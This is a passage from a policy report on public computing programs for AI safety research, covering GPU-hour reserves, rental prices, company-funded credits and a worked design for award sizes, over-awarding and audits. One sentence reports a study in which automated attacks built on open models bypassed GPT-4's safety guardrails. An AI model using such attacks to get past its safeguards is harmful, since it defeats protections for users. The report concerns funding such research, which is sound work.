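A stronger reason to favor safety researchers is that each GPU-hour given to them is more likely to support work that nobody would otherwise have done. A startup that uses AI to design materials can raise money from investors if a government refuses it computing time, but a nonprofit that tests other people's models for dangerous behavior has nothing comparable to sell.

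A government can set aside computing for safety research without having to show that it deserves more than cancer research, which also benefits the public, because the amount is small. A hundred safety projects a year with 20,000 GPU-hours each would use 2 million GPU-hours, or about 4% of what Isambard-AI can supply. The operator could release any unused hours to other users every month.

### Whether staff and models are scarcer than chips

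Safety researchers may need people more than GPUs. Employing a researcher for six months at $150,000 a year costs $75,000, more than twice the computing cost of the most expensive of the three projects. Bas and Acelas, who want more public compute for safety, acknowledge that academics often struggle to use large amounts productively. In its June 2025 call, the UK asked applicants to show that they were held back by a lack of computing rather than expertise.

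Some evidence also points to a shortage of chips. The Center for AI Safety closed its cluster to most newcomers, which it would not have had to do if GPUs had been plentiful. In 2024, when NAIRR was asking specifically for work on safe and trustworthy AI, NSF's director said reviewers had rated 50 projects favorably but the resources to scale them weren't yet available, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. Both examples are a year or more old, and neither shows how many safety teams would choose GPUs over another salary.

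Whether compute or staff would help more probably depends on the team. A professor with three doctoral students already has people, and 20,000 free GPU-hours could double what they get done. A new nonprofit with two employees would benefit more from a third employee. Grants that pay for both compute and staff, as the Alignment Project's do, spare funders from guessing which one a team needs. The UK's 2026 call offered only free machine time, which helps only the first kind of team.

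Safety researchers also need access to models, and public GPUs solve only part of that problem. Researchers can download an open-weight model and run it on any machine with enough memory. However many GPU-hours they hold, they can't examine the internal workings of a closed model unless the company lets them. But work on open models can still reveal a lot about closed ones. In one study that used the Center for AI Safety's cluster, automatic attacks developed on open models also bypassed the safety guardrails of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

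Giving researchers access to a shared model can help more than giving them separate GPUs. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an NSF-funded service at Northeastern University, runs large open models and lets researchers inspect and alter their internal calculations from their own computers. NAIRR supplies some of the service's computing. Twenty teams that each loaded the trillion-parameter model would need 320 GPUs during working hours. If they shared one copy, 16 or 32 might be enough, because each team uses the chips for only a small part of the day. A country with few GPUs would probably help more interpretability researchers by paying for a similar service than by making separate awards.

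### Telling safety from other AI research

Reserving compute hours for safety research gives AI researchers a reason to describe their work that way. Some work is hard to classify even when applicants are honest. The Alignment Project, for example, gave a grant to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are developing a training method with more predictable results. Predictability would help people steer models away from harmful behavior. But the researchers will also test whether the method trains models faster and improves their performance, which any AI company would want.

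Program staff regularly make similar judgments. The AI Security Institute assessed more than 800 proposals on criteria that included relevance, and the Federation of American Scientists sorted hundreds of grants using only their abstracts. Careful readers would still disagree about some projects. It helps to ask applicants which harmful behavior they expect to detect, explain or prevent, and how they will know if they have succeeded, because a team that has only relabeled its work will find those questions hard to answer.

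Mistakes also waste little compute when the awards are small. If a fifth of a 2-million-hour reserve went to projects that were really ordinary AI research, the loss would be 400,000 GPU-hours, under 1% of Isambard-AI's yearly capacity, and those projects would presumably still produce something useful. Larger awards carry more risk. A team that wants a million GPU-hours to train a "safer" model may be building a more capable one, and deserves much closer review than a team that wants 10,000 to test an existing model.

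### Credits from the companies under study

Much of the computing for safety research comes from companies whose models the researchers study. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, about a fifth, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also back it. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the field needs independent teams to test different assumptions. She may well mean it, but a company that supports independent research can still dislike a finding about its own model.

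The most likely harm is that researchers avoid subjects that might upset a donor whose credits they will need next year. This would not be visible in published work, so the lack of known cases of interference is weak reassurance. Donors can also learn about critical research early, for example through their seats on NAIRR's matching committee.

Public programs can reduce the risk of donors influencing which projects get compute by leaving those decisions to others. In the Alignment Project, a government institute ran the competition, and expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals. NAIRR lets applicants who want only government-funded resources hide their proposals from its company partners, according to Atkins and colleagues. This could let a researcher test a company's open-weight model on a public machine without the company knowing in advance.

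That protection doesn't cover research on closed models, because the company sees every query. A government could buy API credits at the normal price and distribute them through its own account, so the company wouldn't know which researcher was asking and couldn't withdraw the credits from a critic. The government would need a contract barring the company from singling out the account, and it would have to pay for credits that companies now give away. Ten large evaluations a year at $100,000 each would cost $1 million, less than a thirtieth of the Alignment Project's budget.

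## Setting the rules of a new program: a worked example

Suppose a government gives a new program $20 million a year to provide computing for academics and AI safety researchers. The program has no machine yet and must open within a year. Its designer puts $15 million into GPU time, $2 million into engineers who help researchers run their code, $2 million into credits for commercial services, and $1 million into administration and checks.

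### How many GPU-hours the money buys

Renting an H100 cost $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which doesn't name the index it used. At a rounded price of $3, the $15 million buys 5 million GPU-hours in a full year.

| Price per H100-hour | GPU-hours | GPUs running nonstop | Change in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
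| $2 (a third lower) | 7.5 million | 856 | +50% |
| $3 | 5 million | 571 | n/a |
| $4 (a third higher) | 3.75 million | 428 | −25% |

GPU rental prices could rise or fall within a year. The H100 price on Ornn, a platform for trading computing time, rose 22% in a month to $3.28 in early September, according to 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). One-year H100 contracts rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). But SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows the overall price falling from $6.62 in late 2023 to $2.80 in November 2025, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of servers.

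It also matters whether a price is advertised or actually paid. In mid-October 2026, completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour at neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that specialize in GPUs), while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The two figures cover different providers and dates, so the gap is approximate. A program that buys millions of hours should plan around $2.74, while a researcher who needs eight GPUs next week should expect to pay closer to $3.53.

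In late November, Nvidia's newer B200 chip cost $9.52 an hour, more than three times as much as the H100. The H100 can still be the better buy for safety research. Holding a trillion-parameter model takes either 16 H100s, at about $47 an hour, or a server of eight B200s, at about $76. The B200s would finish a long training run sooner, but a researcher who spends most of the day thinking between experiments gains little from the speed.

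### Who pays for idle chips

The program could own its GPUs, buy rental time in advance, or give researchers vouchers for compute. The designer needs a few assumptions to compare what each option costs per GPU-hour used.

An H100 card costs $25,000 to $35,000, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), though Spheron rents out GPUs and so has some interest in making ownership look expensive. Suppose the server, network and storage bring the total to $45,000 per GPU. Spread over five years, that is $9,000 a year, and electricity, space and operators might add $4,000 a year. Suppose also that the program pays $2.50 an hour for time bought in advance. That is a sixth less than $3, about the discount on one-year contracts in March 2026.

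| | Ownership | Advance purchase | Vouchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for an idle hour | The state | The state | The supplier |
| Cost per used hour at 90% use | $1.65 | $2.78 | $3.00 |
| Cost per used hour at 60% use | $2.47 | $4.17 | $3.00 |
| Cost per used hour at 30% use | $4.95 | $8.33 | $3.00 |
| If the market price falls by a third | The state has overpaid for its chips | The state overpays until the contract ends | Each voucher buys 50% more |
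| If the market price rises by a third | The state's costs don't change | The state's costs don't change until the contract ends | Each voucher buys 25% less |

Owning chips costs less than vouchers if the chips are busy more than about half the time. If the market price falls to $2, that break-even point rises to 74%. Buying GPU time in advance costs less than vouchers only if the chips are busy more than 83% of the time, so India's plan to buy five years of GPU time looks risky when so few of its chips are in use.

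This program should still buy most of its compute time in advance for the first two years. A national machine takes years to open, and researchers can't use vouchers if nobody has GPUs to rent. SemiAnalysis reported that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU in early 2026. After two years, the program can use its own usage records to decide whether to buy a machine.

The program can limit the price risk by signing four one-year contracts that start three months apart, each for a quarter of the capacity. If the price jumps by a third just before one renewal, the program loses about 6% of its hours instead of 25%, and has three months to adjust before the next renewal. Longer contracts would smooth prices further. The spot price of a B200 rose 28% between May and November 2026, but the price of a 24-month contract rose only 14%, according to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*.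 However, a two-year contract would tie the program to one chip, and could leave it paying far more than the market price if a surplus develops.

The staggered start also avoids paying for a full set of GPUs before researchers are ready to use them. In the first year, the program would buy 3.1 million hours and leave about $5.6 million unspent. Its absorption rate would be a little over 70% even if everything went to plan, so the finance ministry should agree beforehand to carry the money over.

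Suppliers usually want about a quarter of a contract's price up front, which is roughly $940,000 for each of the four contracts. The program could lose that money if a supplier went bankrupt, so it should use at least two suppliers.

The $2 million of credits covers needs that the reserved GPUs can't meet. Half pays for queries to closed commercial models, enough for about ten very large evaluations. The other half pays for extra GPUs at short notice, for example when a company releases a new model. At the advertised price of $3.53 an hour, that half buys about 283,000 GPU-hours, or 14 projects of 20,000 hours. The program should cap the hourly price it will pay, because Spheron found H100s renting for $2.20 to $12.29 an hour. A $30,000 credit buys about 13,600 hours at the lowest price and 2,400 at the highest.

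### Award sizes, deadlines and cost-sharing

The program divides its 5 million hours into three sizes of award.

| Award | Typical size | Share of capacity | Deadlines | Time to decide | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10,000 hours over three months | 1 million hours | Every two weeks | One week | Two weeks |
| Medium | 50,000 hours over a year | 2.5 million hours | Four a year | Six weeks | Three months |
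| Large | 250,000 hours over a year | 1.5 million hours | Two a year | Three months | Six months |

A small award covers a typical set of fine-tuning experiments, and a medium award covers a study of a very large model's internals with many hours left over. A large award would run 28 GPUs for a year or about 340 for a month, enough to train a modest model. Applicants state the fewest hours that would be useful to them, and the program never awards less than that.

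Safety projects get first claim on 1 million hours across all three sizes, enough for 50 projects of 20,000 hours. Each month, the program releases any unclaimed hours to other applicants.

The program doesn't require researchers to contribute cash, because that would exclude small nonprofits and the evidence that it improves selection is weak. Instead, applicants name the person who will run the jobs and the date that person can start, and the award doesn't begin until then.

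### How many hours to award

If projects use a fraction *u* of their hours on average, the program fills its GPUs by awarding

Hours to award = capacity ÷ *u*

Projects on Argonne's Polaris machine used 55% of their awarded hours in 2024. If projects in the new program use 60% of theirs, the program should award 1.67 times its capacity (1 ÷ 0.6), or 8.3 million hours.

This formula gets the average right, but individual projects vary, and the variation matters a lot when there are few of them. The program has room for six large projects running at full size. Suppose each one independently has a 60% chance of using all its hours and otherwise uses none. The table also shows a program with room for 60 smaller projects that awards 100.

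| Projects awarded | Room for | Hours awarded ÷ capacity | Chance that demand is at least a sixth too high | Average utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 0% | 60% |
| 8 | 6 | 1.33 | 11% | 78% |
| 10 | 6 | 1.67 | 38% | 90% |
| 12 | 6 | 2.00 | 67% | 96% |
| 100 | 60 | 1.67 | 2.5% | 97% |

With ten large projects, the program would break its promises to at least one of them more than a third of the time. With 100 small projects and the same factor, serious overloads would be rare because heavy use by some projects would mostly offset light use by others. Demand would still slightly exceed capacity almost half the time, but this would only make queues somewhat longer.

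Few real projects use all or none of their allocation, so the risk from chance alone is lower than in the table. But projects are not independent. If a conference deadline raised everyone's use from 60% to 75%, demand would be 25% above capacity, and having more projects wouldn't help.

The program should therefore award 1.33 times capacity for large projects and 1.67 times for the others. That comes to eight large awards, about 83 medium and 167 small, totaling 7.8 million hours. Small jobs can fill the gaps that large projects leave. In the first year, before it knows its own value of *u*, the program should use 1.33 for all projects. If that proves too low, it can make more awards in the next round, but it can't easily withdraw hours from projects that are using them.

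### Engineers or more chips

The $2 million for support pays for 13 engineers at $150,000 each. Spent on GPU time instead, it would buy another 667,000 hours, 13% more than the program has. If *u* is the share of hours in use without engineers, they pay for themselves when they raise it to

*u* × 17 ÷ 15

where 17 and 15 are the millions of dollars spent on GPU time without and with engineers. If projects would use 60% of their hours without help, the engineers have to raise that to 68%. The rental price makes no difference, because it changes both sides equally.

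Over-awarding makes the case for engineers harder to prove. If the program can fill nearly all its GPUs just by making more awards, engineers can't add many used hours, so they have to get at least 13% more useful work out of each hour. There was room for that in the academic AI cluster that Lei and colleagues studied, where GPUs were working for 61% of the time that jobs held them. Raising that to 69% would be enough.

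Engineers also help newcomers, who gain least from over-awarding. A program meant to widen access should count this help as a benefit even if total use doesn't change.

The program could test whether dedicated engineers increase use by giving one to half of its medium projects, chosen at random, and giving the rest only a help desk. One year of data would not be enough. If projects' use typically varies by 30 percentage points around the average, a comparison of about 40 projects with another 40 has a margin of error of about 13 points, which is larger than the eight-point gain the program is looking for. After three years the margin would be about seven points. Until then, it would be sensible to hire six or seven engineers and add more only if they get more requests than they can handle.

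### Recall and reporting

For year-long awards, the program compares each project's use with its own quarterly plan after four and eight months, and takes back half of any shortfall, as NERSC does. A small award lapses if the project has run nothing after 30 days and doesn't answer a message.

The program shouldn't automatically give recalled hours to other projects. It has promised 7.8 million hours but owns only 5 million, so it has no GPU time to back many of the recalled hours. Suppose it recalls 600,000 hours after four months. If its forecast shows the GPUs full for the rest of the year, it should cancel all 600,000. If the forecast shows 300,000 hours idle, it should award 500,000, since new projects will also use only about 60% of what they get.

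Every month the program publishes the hours it bought, awarded and delivered to running jobs, the hours applicants requested, and the median wait for a decision. It also reports how heavily jobs used the chips assigned to them. Supplier contracts have to require job records in one standard format from the first day.

### What faster spending costs

Quick decisions let in more weak projects. Suppose a full review takes applicants, reviewers and staff a combined 60 hours per application, and the program replaces it with a ten-hour check for small awards. With 400 applications a year and time worth $60 an hour, the light check saves $1.2 million a year. If it doubles the share of small awards that go to weak projects from 10% to 20%, the program wastes another 100,000 GPU-hours, worth $300,000, so the light check is still clearly better.

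Large awards, by contrast, justify a full review, because reviewing 20 applications costs $72,000 and one bad award can waste $750,000. Approved large projects should start with a tenth of their hours and get the rest once they show that their code runs well.

Fraud is another risk, because a dishonest user can resell free GPU time or mine cryptocurrency with it. Confirming each applicant's identity with their institution stops the crudest attempts. After that, random audits of job records work better than longer application forms. If eight of the 167 small awards are fraudulent, auditing a random 10% gives a 57% chance of catching at least one, and auditing 20% raises that to 83%.

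The most expensive mistake may be funding research that would have happened anyway, because usage figures don't reveal it. The program can measure this by choosing among applicants of similar quality by lottery, then asking winners and losers a year later whether they finished their projects. If 45 of 50 winners finished, and 20 of 50 losers finished using other computing, the awards made the difference for about 25 projects, half of those funded. If the losers do nearly as well as the winners, the program should move its hours to people with fewer alternatives.

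### The rules and their warning signs

| Rule | Early warning sign |
|---|---|
| Buy a year of GPU time in four contracts, three months apart, from at least two suppliers. | A renewal attracts one bid, or the price is more than 15% above the budgeted one. |
| Offer three award sizes and ask for the smallest useful amount. | Most applicants request the maximum. |
| Decide on small awards every two weeks, medium ones four times a year and large ones twice. | Small applicants wait more than a month, or applicants pile up at the medium deadline because the small awards are too small. |
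| Charge no cash, but start an award only when a named person is ready to run jobs. | More than a fifth of projects run nothing in their first 30 days. |
| Keep 1 million hours for safety research and release unclaimed hours monthly. | Most of the reserve goes unclaimed two months in a row, or applicants can't say which harmful behavior they are studying. |
| Award 1.33 times capacity to large projects and 1.67 times to others, and update both factors every quarter. | Large jobs wait more than two days to start, or GPUs are busy less than 80% of the time. |
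| Spend up to 10% of the budget on engineers, and hire them in stages. | After a year, new projects take as long as before to run their first job, and their jobs work the chips no harder. |
| Recall half of any shortfall after four and eight months. | Use jumps in the week before each check and then drops. |
| Cap the hourly price that credits will cover, and set one deadline for opening an account and a later one for spending. | A quarter of recipients haven't opened an account after 60 days. |
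| Check small projects lightly and audit a random fifth of them. | More than one audit in 20 finds a serious problem. |
| Review large projects fully and release a tenth of their hours first. | Almost every project passes the trial stage, including those that later stall. |
| Draw lots among similar applicants and follow up with the losers. | Most losers complete the same project without the award. |
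| Publish hours bought, awarded and used every month. | Ministers quote the number of GPUs or the money spent, and the monthly figures come out late. |
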